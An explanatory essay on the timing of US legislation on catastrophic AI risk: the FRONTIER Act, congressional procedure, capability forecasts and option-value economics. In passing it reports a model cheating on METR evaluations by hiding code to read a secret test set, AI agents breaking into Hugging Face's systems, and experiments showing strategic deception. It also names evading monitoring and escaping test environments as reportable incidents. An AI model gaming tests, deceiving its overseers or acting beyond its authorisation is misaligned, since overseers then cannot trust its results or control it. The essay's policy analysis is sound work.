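# Act now or leave it to a later Congress: timing arguments in United States legislation on extreme AI risk

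## How Congress's calendar works and which AI bills are before it

Members of the United States Congress disagree about when to pass a law on the most severe risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some want a federal statute now. Others would leave it to a later Congress, which might understand the technology better and write better rules. Legislators who take the risks seriously can hold either view, so much of the argument is about how much the country loses with each year of delay and what it could gain by deciding later.

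In September 2026, a few weeks before the midterm elections, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, drafted a letter asking the House of Representatives to return to Washington and stay in session until Congress advanced AI safeguards (Solender, 2026, *Scoop*). According to *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026), 107 House Democrats backed the request. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, had meanwhile told NBC that Congress could not rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* "It's got to be done right," he said in remarks quoted in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026). House members went home until after the election.

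### Extreme risk and "catastrophic risk"

An extreme risk is the possibility that AI causes mass death, damage on a national scale or a lasting loss of human control. Legislators usually use "catastrophic risk", a narrower concept that a court could apply, and each bill has its own definition of it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the most detailed federal proposal of the year, defines catastrophic risk for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. As part of that incident, the model must also have given help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carried out a cyberattack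 without meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

State legislators have set similar thresholds for harm. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, found that current state measures use thresholds of more than 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion in damage. These measures include California's SB 53, a transparency law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill by the same senator. The European Union's rules also cover disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm.

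The bill's definition of catastrophic risk only partly overlaps with extreme risk. A cyberattack that destroyed $1.1 billion of property would meet the definition without threatening the country. A gradual loss of human control, with no single incident that killed people or wrecked property, would be an extreme risk but fall outside the definition. People who doubt the extinction scenarios may therefore still want such a law soon, while those who believe them may find it too narrow.

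### The congressional calendar

A Congress lasts two years. The 119th began in January 2025 and ends at noon on January 3, 2027, and the 120th runs from then until January 2029. A bill that has not become law by the end of its Congress lapses, even if one chamber has passed it. Members can introduce the same text in the next Congress, but it starts over in committee and needs new votes in both chambers. Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, a Republican, introduced an AI accountability bill in November 2023, and it lapsed with the 118th Congress. In September 2026, nearly three years after introducing it, they were revising it with Senator Ted Cruz, WLRN reported.

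A Congress lasts two years, but recesses make its working time much shorter. A bill normally goes first to a committee, whose chair decides whether it gets a hearing and a vote, and then waits for the majority's leaders to give it time on the floor. Sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, a little over five months before the 119th Congress expired, and the pre-election recess alone took more than seven weeks of that time.

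The lame-duck session runs from the November election until the new Congress opens in January, and members who have lost or are retiring still vote in it. In 2026 the House was due back on November 9, which left it eight weeks at most, including holidays. The outgoing majority still controls the agenda during the session, so a party that expects to take over has a reason to wait. WBOI's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported in September that Democrats appeared ready to wait because they anticipated winning at least one chamber, while Republicans could not agree on an approach. Democrats went on to win both chambers. This electoral reason for waiting is separate from the arguments for waiting to learn more about AI.

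In the Senate, ending debate on most bills takes 60 of 100 votes. The exception is budget reconciliation, which needs only 51, according to the Office of Speaker Mike Johnson's *Congressional Democrats Are Constantly on the Wrong Side of 90/10 Issues*. Senate rules exclude from reconciliation any provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, so a law about audits and incident reports would be very unlikely to qualify. A frontier AI statute therefore needs votes from both parties unless one of them holds 60 seats. The Senate reached such a bipartisan majority on November 9, when it voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that also deals with the energy costs of data centers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's review of the pending proposals.

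The President can veto any bill Congress passes. Overriding him takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. At the end of a Congress, he can also block a bill by not signing it. He has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign a bill or return it, and if Congress adjourns for good before then, an unsigned bill dies with no chance of an override. A contested AI bill would have had to reach the White House by about December 20, 2026, to avoid this "pocket veto".

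President Donald Trump, who on September 14 called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", holds the veto until his term ends on January 20, 2029. Leaving the matter to the 120th Congress changes who sets the agenda in both chambers, but Trump would still be able to veto any bill it passes. A different president would take office soon after the 121st Congress begins.

Supporters of a stalled bill often try to attach it to a must-pass bill, one that Congress passes nearly every year, such as the defense authorization. A must-pass bill already has a place on the floor, and a president hesitates to veto it over one section. In *House Republicans may stick around* (2026), Semafor expected House action in September to stay largely within such bills, with Republicans playing down AI work. Opponents of regulation can use must-pass bills too. In November 2025, a letter from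 the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) protested any attempt to use the defense authorization to impose a moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Crowell & Moring saw possible movement on AI chip exports in the 2026 lame-duck session and discussed frontier safety as business for the next Congress.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a larger discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had in June 2026. The opening title of that draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), dealt with the governance of frontier AI. Seven weeks later they introduced a separate frontier bill with four cosponsors, two from each party, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced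 AI* (2026). The June draft had a subtitle that included whistleblower protections, but none of the July bill's nine sections covers them. The bill became H.R. 9925, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* entry shows it pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with a second referral to the Science Committee. It had 11 cosponsors by mid-November, and a revised text followed that month. The provisions described below are from the July text.

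The bill sorts developers into tiers by size, and each tier adds duties to those of the tiers below it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the compute threshold as 10²⁶ operations (a hundred trillion trillion), counting both the original training and later modifications. The money thresholds cover the preceding 36 months and include affiliated companies.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties | When they start |
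|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Transparency report with each new or substantially modified model; report of critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Transparency reports at once; incident reports through a channel due within 180 days of enactment |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Published safety framework; yearly independent audit; registration | One year after enactment, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later |
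| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organization, with a report at least every six months | One year after the government licenses the first organization able to take the work, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official, so the appointment would not have to wait for Senate confirmation. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for the safety frameworks and to write the licensing rules for outside assessors. The Under Secretary could later raise the compute and money thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, those models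 could fall below the thresholds, and covering them would take another act of Congress.

Under the bill, a yearly audit of each large developer checks whether the company has followed its own published framework. For very large developers, independent verification organizations also judge whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough. Their standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. There is no agreed method for that calculation, and the bill does not supply one. Organizations applying for a license propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary decides whether these are adequate. Congress could therefore enact the duty before experts had settled how to measure compliance. Supporters of early action can count that as flexibility, while skeptics will object that the law commits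 the government to a test it does not yet know how to run.

Incident reporting requires less prior agreement. A "critical safety incident" includes theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work), harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes, and loss of control of a model. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A loss of control counts even if nobody dies, although the bill does not define the term.

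The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer has enough information to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* describes a letter by ten members of both parties, according to which OpenAI disclosed that it had not known of the attack for roughly a week. The 72 hours would not have started during that week, so the reporting duty alone would not have revealed the attack any sooner. The bill would still have required OpenAI to report promptly what it knew, and the bill's audits might have exposed weak monitoring beforehand.

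The emergency power is the provision that could take effect fastest. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. The procedure has two stages:

- A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts at most 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can dispense with both if the danger is too close.
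- A final order needs a written finding with its factual basis. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a new finding from the facts at that time.

A developer has ten days to request a hearing on a provisional order. The Secretary must decide within 30 days and bears the burden of showing the evidence is adequate. Courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except on constitutional claims. Breaking an order carries a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and a person who does so willfully faces up to ten years in prison.

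The bill attaches no waiting period to this power. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary, so that office must be filled, but no regulations are needed first. The threshold for using the power is high. A model's escape from a test environment would trigger a report to the federal government, but an order to stop the model would require a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. No federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk in any other way. The bill would also bar states from placing new duties of the same kind on developers.

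The bill's sponsors differ in how much they claim for it. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said that "the window to get AI policy right is closing". Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted a bill that could pass in the 119th Congress and called this one imperfect and "only the first step". On his account, a later Congress would still have work to do even if this bill passed.

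### Other proposals

Several other proposals circulated during the 119th Congress, not all of them formal bills. Those most directly relevant to extreme risk follow, starting with the one that would change the most at once.

- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring.
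- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing program, as AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) summarizes it, and developers above a compute threshold would have to submit their models before selling them, in the account of Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.
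- The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would oblige developers of advanced systems to keep a means of shutting them down, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.
- Klobuchar's Senate proposal with Thune and Cruz, still in draft in September, would make companies legally responsible for mitigating their models' harms, according to unnamed sources whom Politico cited.
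- The SAFE AI Act, which Senator Mark Warner outlined in July, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead a process for testing and verifying models, and would prohibit software meant to bypass their safety controls.

The order of the middle entries is debatable. The Kill Switch Act covers systems already in use, but its shutdown power applies only once an incident occurs, whereas the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would, within months, require a government test of every covered model. Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes its testing program as lasting up to seven years unless Congress renews it, with a plan for a permanent system within 360 days of enactment.

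Only the Sanders-Casar bill resembles the "emergency moratorium" that Johnson told CNN Congress had to resist. In his letter, Liccardo said the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act deserved consideration, and both would let development continue unless an official ordered otherwise. Johnson also warned, in TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, that government could "smother American innovation", and this wider objection does apply to those two bills. But it is an objection to what a law might contain, so it would apply in 2027 as much as in 2026 unless the delay produced a better law.

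## The case for urgency, and how long a law takes to work

Johnson's case for waiting depends on the gains from delay, while the case against waiting depends on the losses. In this dispute, urgency means how much the country loses for each period of delay, which differs from the size of the risk.

If an asteroid were going to hit the Earth in 80 years and kill 100 million people, and engineers knew how to deflect it in ten years, a government could delay the mission by two years and lose almost nothing. It would still have 68 years in which to start. If a dam above a town of 5,000 people were going to fail in six years, and a replacement took five years to build, a two-year delay would mean finishing the new dam a year after the old one collapsed. The dam would be the more urgent problem, even though the asteroid would threaten 20,000 times as many people.

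A statute works like the dam, because it takes time to build. Suppose Congress could pass an AI law in December 2026, and its duties needed two years to take hold. The law would protect people from December 2028. If Congress passed it in December 2028 instead, protection would begin in December 2030. The delay costs whatever harm the law would have prevented between those two dates. Earlier harm drops out of the comparison because neither law would have been working yet, and later harm drops out because both would. In symbols:

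cost of delay = P × H × R

The expected harm from delay is P × H × R, where P is the probability that the harm occurs in the unprotected period, H is its size, and R is the share of it that the law would prevent. In a hypothetical case where a two-year delay carries a 2 percent chance of a million deaths and the law would prevent a tenth of them, the delay would add 2,000 expected deaths. This estimate does not include the value of what Congress might learn during those two years.

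The argument for legislating now has four premises:

- Dangerous AI capabilities may arrive within a few years.
- A statute needs a long lead time, counted from the bill's introduction until its duties bind and officials can enforce them.
- The harm may be irreversible.
- A law passed now would reduce it.

Advocates can easily argue for urgency without defending the last of these. *The Cost of Congressional Inaction on AI Legislation* (2025), published by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy four days after the 118th Congress ended, mostly argues that AI is advancing faster than Congress is acting. Over two years, leaders in both chambers had convened experts and introduced frameworks but produced little more than recommendations. In that time, developers built systems that could clone voices, operate a computer and reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.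 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and the nonprofit Redwood Research also showed in experiments that a model could deceive people strategically. The Center concluded that each day without a law widened the gap between what AI could do and what the law covered, probably irreversibly.

A widening gap is a reason to expect losses later, but the essay names no harm from 2023 or 2024 that a federal statute would have prevented. Cloned voices and fake videos fall far short of extreme risk. The essay also cites the European Union as proof that regulation need not hamper progress, an example that became somewhat weaker when the EU postponed parts of its AI Act in 2026. The group's prediction that the subject would become more pressing held up better. When the 119th Congress was ending in the same way, advocates could point to AI agents that had broken into a real company.

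### When dangerous capabilities might arrive

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by more than twenty years. The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*. In the November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They mean, roughly, an AI so capable that a company would rather keep it and dismiss its human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without any AI. Such a system could do the research that produces its own successors, so progress might then become very fast. They also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Both forecasts cover 2027, the first year of the 120th Congress.

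Less than three months earlier Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, had seen a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The main reason for the change was a report from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), four researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores was rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI itself. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI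 alone had raised the pace to 1.7 times its historical level, which had less than a 4 percent chance of happening under even their most aggressive model.

There are good reasons to hold the METR figure loosely. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. The estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how analysts treat the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when they include other companies' models, as Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds a caveat of METR's own, that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better by comparison. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its researchers had changed their minds about this several times and had little confidence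 in the conclusion. OpenAI then published richer data about its own models and found only a small increase in their rate of progress on a similar metric, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026)

Other forecasters who expect fast progress are a little less sure of 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year at somewhat under 50 percent, but would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. That is still within the 120th Congress. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches people across most intellectual work) in 2028 or 2029, late in the 120th Congress or early in the 121st. In December 2025 he had said five to ten years. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI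 chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, he has also acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments take the technology seriously.

The longest timeline comes from a panel of experts and skilled forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its median date for AGI, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, is 2050, during the 131st Congress. The panel's definition of AGI explains part of the gap with other forecasts. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison of AI forecasts, notes that the panel's AGI must outperform the top tenth of experts on 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. A system could fall well short of that and still be very good at AI research or at breaking into computers. The panel also answered in April and May, before METR went to Anthropic.

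The most serious challenge to the early dates comes from data on ordinary work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the forecasts with what OpenAI and Google have published about their own internal use of AI. He finds that the tasks AI can reliably handle there are much shorter than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap grew between June and October. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six leading models real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's own capability index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

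People who believe the early dates can reply that skeptics' recent forecasts have been less accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that skilled forecasters had underestimated it most, AI experts had also underestimated it, and company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Eighteen months is a short record, and if benchmarks overstate real ability, faster progress on them than forecast is weaker evidence than it seems. But the premise is only that dangerous capabilities *may* arrive soon. Someone who gave the AI Futures group a one-in-ten chance of being right would still have to accept a chance of at least 3.5 to 6.5 percent that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028.

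None of these dates is a forecast of when a catastrophe will happen. Thezvi distinguishes the arrival of a capability from the "point of no return", after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and thinks it possible but unlikely that humanity passes that point in 2027. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster kills very many people or the government is overthrown. Mother Jones describes such near-term fears as outliers even among people who work on AI safety, most of whom expect the extreme risks to be a few years away.

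### How far a trend could run in one Congress

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon has grown exponentially, so its doubling time determines how much it could grow during a two-year Congress. It would grow about 11-fold if it doubled every seven months, and 64-fold if it doubled every four.

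METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months, based on models released since 2019. Four months is close to the estimates of 4 and 4.5 months in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November 20 update put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the horizon of the best models at roughly one working week. If a four-month trend held for two years, models would handle tasks of 64 working weeks by late 2028. On the seven-month trend, they would reach 11 weeks. At 3.6 months, they would reach about 100 weeks, so shortening the doubling time from four months by less than two weeks adds more than half a year to the projected task length.

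The starting point is uncertain too. METR runs a model on tasks of known length, fits a curve relating length to success, and uses it to estimate the length at which the model succeeds half the time. If the model solves nearly all of the longest tasks, that length is beyond the range tested, and small changes in method can change the estimate a lot. Longer tasks would help, but timing a person on a month-long task means paying them for a month's work, so researchers use estimates instead. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

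Cheating makes a model's time horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of a secret test set. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated.

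Even a perfectly measured time horizon would be a poor guide to danger. METR's suite consists largely of software tasks that a computer can score, and danger does not rise in proportion to the length of the programming project a model can complete. Harm also depends on whether the model has the relevant skill, who can use it, what it tries to do unprompted, and how good the defenses are. A short horizon can also understate the danger, since a skilled attacker may need only hours to exploit a flaw in a hospital's network. The AI Futures Project has moved away from using the time horizon as its main guide, partly because nobody knows what horizon a model would need to replace human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

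The calculation does show that, on either trend, a member of Congress who took office in January 2025 and stopped following the subject would have badly misjudged the systems of December 2026.

### How long laws take to bind

Recent AI laws give a rough idea of the lead time.

| Measure | Starting point | When duties bind and officials can enforce them | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Proposal, April 2021 | Duties from August 2025; European Commission can fine developers from August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
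| New York's RAISE Act | Bill introduced, March 2025 | January 2027 | About 22 months |
| California's SB 53 | Bill introduced, January 2025 | January 2026 | About 12 months |
| Illinois's yearly audits of large developers | Already enacted by July 2026 | 2028 | At least 17 months from enactment alone |
| Significant federal regulation | Agency begins work | Agency completes the rule | About 4 years on average |

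The last row comes from a 2009 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The 16 cases it examined took from about one year to nearly 14. When a federal statute leaves details to an agency, this time is added to the time Congress takes to pass the statute, although Congress can set a deadline, as the FRONTIER Act does.

A skeptic can point out that California's SB 53 took a year and that most of the delay in the other cases was a choice. Legislators negotiated for a long time and then gave companies a grace period. A Congress that was frightened enough could pass a short law and make it binding immediately. The long lead time would then reflect how legislators usually behave, rather than the minimum time a law needs.

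The reply is that a legal duty can bind companies long before it has much effect. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, gives the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a bare framework that describes its safety practices in general terms. The statute gives the state no realistic way to demand more. Illinois requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards", but its law does not explicitly empower any agency to define those standards for AI, and the companies pay their own auditors. Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. Writing rules that prevent this takes an agency, time and people who understand the subject.

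The executive branch can move quickly without a new law. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock treats the episode as evidence for his side because the government was apparently caught by surprise and improvised under powers that Congress had written for other purposes, with no due process for the company. He does not claim to know whether the decision was right.

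### Bullock's argument about federal expertise

Bullock wrote about the Obernolte-Trahan discussion draft, the parent of the FRONTIER Act, and his argument for building federal capacity has five steps:

1. AI might turn out to have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two.
2. If it does, serious regulation may be necessary.
3. The federal government would almost certainly have to do this work. It has far more expertise and money than any state, and only it can realistically take on complex national security projects.
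4. An agency cannot build the competence for such work in days, or even months.
5. So the government should start building it as soon as possible.

The argument rests on weaker assumptions than the full case for urgency. Danger need only be possible, and nobody has to know today which rules would be right. A technical staff that can read a safety evaluation is useful whether the eventual law is strict or mild. In an essay for AI Frontiers, Bullock (2026) describes the wider strategy, which he developed with Christoph Winter and calls "radical optionality". Governments would hold off on restrictive rules but collect information from developers, protect whistleblowers and hire talent, so that they could regulate competently if they had to. He cites the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which has ten times the funding of its American counterpart.

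Some conservatives accept the factual premise. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump's movement, complains in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that federal agencies lacked the staff, mandate and technical capacity to foresee trends such as AI's demand for energy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Competent Bureaucracy* (2026) argues more generally that laws remain "expressions of intent" when agencies cannot administer them.

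Libertarians reasonably worry about the last step, because an agency with experts and legal powers may look for reasons to use them. Bullock concedes that he cannot promise otherwise, but replies that if public demand for regulation surges after some shock, companies would be better off with a government able to respond precisely. People who already favor strict rules think that capacity alone is too little, though better than nothing.

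The fifth step also does not lead directly to a frontier AI statute, because Congress could pay for more experts at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, through an ordinary spending bill. But money would not give those experts access to what developers know or the authority to act on it, so the argument supports a reporting law as well as a budget. It gives less support to audits or licensing this year. The argument is also weaker if the danger is decades away, because by 2050 the experts hired in 2027 will have left and their knowledge will be out of date.

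Bullock judged the June draft harmful on balance because for three years it would have blocked all state laws specifically regulating AI development, including future laws on subjects far from catastrophic risk. But he also warned critics who rejected the draft outright that they were underrating the urgency.

### Harm that a later law could not repair

Congress could not undo mass death or a lasting loss of human control. If it could, delay would be much less dangerous, because Congress could wait for a harm, compensate the victims and write a law based on what had happened.

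Some less dramatic events are also hard to reverse. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and might take the model's weights as well. Once a government or criminal group has copied a file, no law can get it back. The gap between technology and law is a weaker example, because Congress can close it by passing an adequate law, although the Center for AI Policy called it probably irreversible.

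An opponent can accept all this and still question whether disaster would come without warning. If a model is likely to cause a $10 million accident before it causes an irreversible one, Congress will have a warning in time and can wait for it. The reply is that the warning is useful only if the time between the two accidents is longer than the time needed to legislate, and the table above suggests an interval of one to five years. Thezvi expects the loss of the ability to change course to be gradual, with no single moment marking it, so Congress might also fail to recognize the warning. Irreversibility therefore adds most to the case for early action when warnings are short or ambiguous, and adds little urgency when they are long and clear, though it still makes the loss larger.

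### What a law passed now would change

Advocates of urgency tend to put the least effort into defending the claim that a law would reduce the danger, and that claim can be challenged on several grounds. Federal duties on American developers do not bind a laboratory in China. An administration that dislikes a law can neglect it, and Bullock notes that Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick, whose department would run the system, has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. The June draft also did not make clear what would happen if an auditor found a company's precautions inadequate. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) want Congress to act swiftly, mainly to restore public trust in AI, but warn that any framework it passes will not matter if the executive branch can bypass it with export controls.

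Bullock answers that even a badly administered statute gives officials legal powers they can use once they become worried enough. That is plausible, and it fits how quickly the administration changed its tone in 2026. But it implies only that R, in the formula for the cost of delay, is greater than zero, and nobody has a good estimate of how much greater.

The law's own timetable would add further delay. Suppose the 120th Congress enacted the July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act on July 1, 2027. The emergency power would exist as soon as someone filled the Under Secretary's office. If the Under Secretary used the full 180 days, the rules on safety frameworks and licensing would follow in late December 2027. Yearly audits would become mandatory in July 2028. Continuing outside assessment of the very largest developers would begin a year after the government licensed the first organization capable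 of doing it, so probably not before the end of 2028.

If the AI Futures forecast is right, almost all of this would come too late, so Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which is closer to the Sanders-Casar bill than to the FRONTIER Act. If Hassabis's dates are right, the audits might run for a few months or a year before AGI arrived, and a two-year delay would probably mean having no audits before then. If the panel's median is right, ten more Congresses will sit between the 120th and the one in office in 2050. An ordinary regulatory statute is therefore most urgent for people who expect the danger between about 2029 and the early 2030s. Those who expect it in 2027 need a law that works within weeks, and of the FRONTIER Act's main provisions, only the emergency power comes close.

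## The value of waiting for better information

The formula for the cost of delay leaves out the value of waiting, which is the expected gain from deciding later with better information instead of committing now. This gain can justify postponing a law even when the law's expected benefits exceed its costs.

Economists developed the idea for decisions about land. Suppose an official must decide whether to allow a mine in a wild valley. The mine would be worth $100 million. The untouched valley is worth either nothing or $180 million, with equal probability, and a study could show which. On average the valley is worth $90 million, so an official who had to choose today would approve the mine. Now suppose the official waits for the study, which costs $10 million. Half the time the country gets a $100 million mine, and half the time it keeps a $180 million valley. The average is $140 million,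 or $130 million after the cost of waiting, which is $30 million better than approving the mine today. Waiting is better because the official can still approve the mine later but could not restore the valley after mining it.

Arrow and Fisher analyzed choices of this kind in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year. Arrow and Fisher called the extra value of preserving the valley "quasi-option value". It comes entirely from the chance to learn and does not depend on any dislike of risk. The original results covered all-or-nothing choices, and later economists disputed how far they extend. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the effect holds more widely than most had recognized but fails for people who strongly prefer to keep consumption even over time.

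A statute resembles the mine in that legislators, agencies and companies put money and effort into it that they cannot recover if the rules turn out to be useless. Parisi and colleagues built a model of lawmaking on this comparison in 2004. As Fagan and Khan summarize it, lawmakers delay to the extent that four conditions hold, and frontier AI meets them unevenly:

- *The spending on the law is sunk.* Drafting and the first year of compliance work are sunk, but Congress can stop paying for future audits.
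- *The legal environment is becoming more certain.* This is doubtful for AI, given METR's growing difficulty in measuring what the newest models can do.
- *The value of having the rule rises over time.* It probably does, if models keep getting more capable.
- *The rule's immediate benefits are small.* People who expect the danger in the 2040s can accept this, but people who expect it in 2028 cannot.

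Rinehart (2025) applied the argument to AI bills in *The Value of Waiting*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. In finance, a "real option" gives a company the right, but not the obligation, to take up an opportunity later. Rinehart argued that regulators hold a similar option, and that a widening gap between technology and law is often a reason to wait and see where problems appear. He was mainly criticizing state bills, and he listed tools governments already had, including consumer protection powers, product recalls and more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI.

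The comparison with finance is weaker for Congress than for a company, which can use an option it owns whenever it likes. Congress has to find the votes. Having the choice to wait can hurt a voting body, though not a single decision-maker, because a later majority may refuse to act on what everyone has learned. Rinehart also wrote that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention". If so, Congress would have a reason to require testing and incident reports soon, even if it left restrictions for later.

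### When the harm is irreversible too

Postponing an AI law might cause a permanent loss, unlike leaving a valley undeveloped. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) describes two irreversibilities that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out. A policy's sunk costs are a reason to wait, but preventing permanent damage is a "sunk benefit" and a reason to act early.

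In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (2001), Pindyck worked through a case in which the savings from waiting nearly equal the damage it adds. A government can spend $2 billion to stop a pollutant that would otherwise do an expected $2.5 billion of damage, so ordinary analysis would favor the policy, with a net gain of $0.5 billion. But in ten years the government will learn whether each ton does half as much harm as it now appears to, or one and a half times as much. Waiting saves an expected $1.330 billion in policy costs, because half the time the government never spends the money, and otherwise it spends it later. It also adds an expected $1.243 billion in damage, so the government should wait, by a margin of $87 million. If the pollutant decays at 1 percent a year instead of 2 percent, the added damage rises to $1.492 billion, and the government should act at once.

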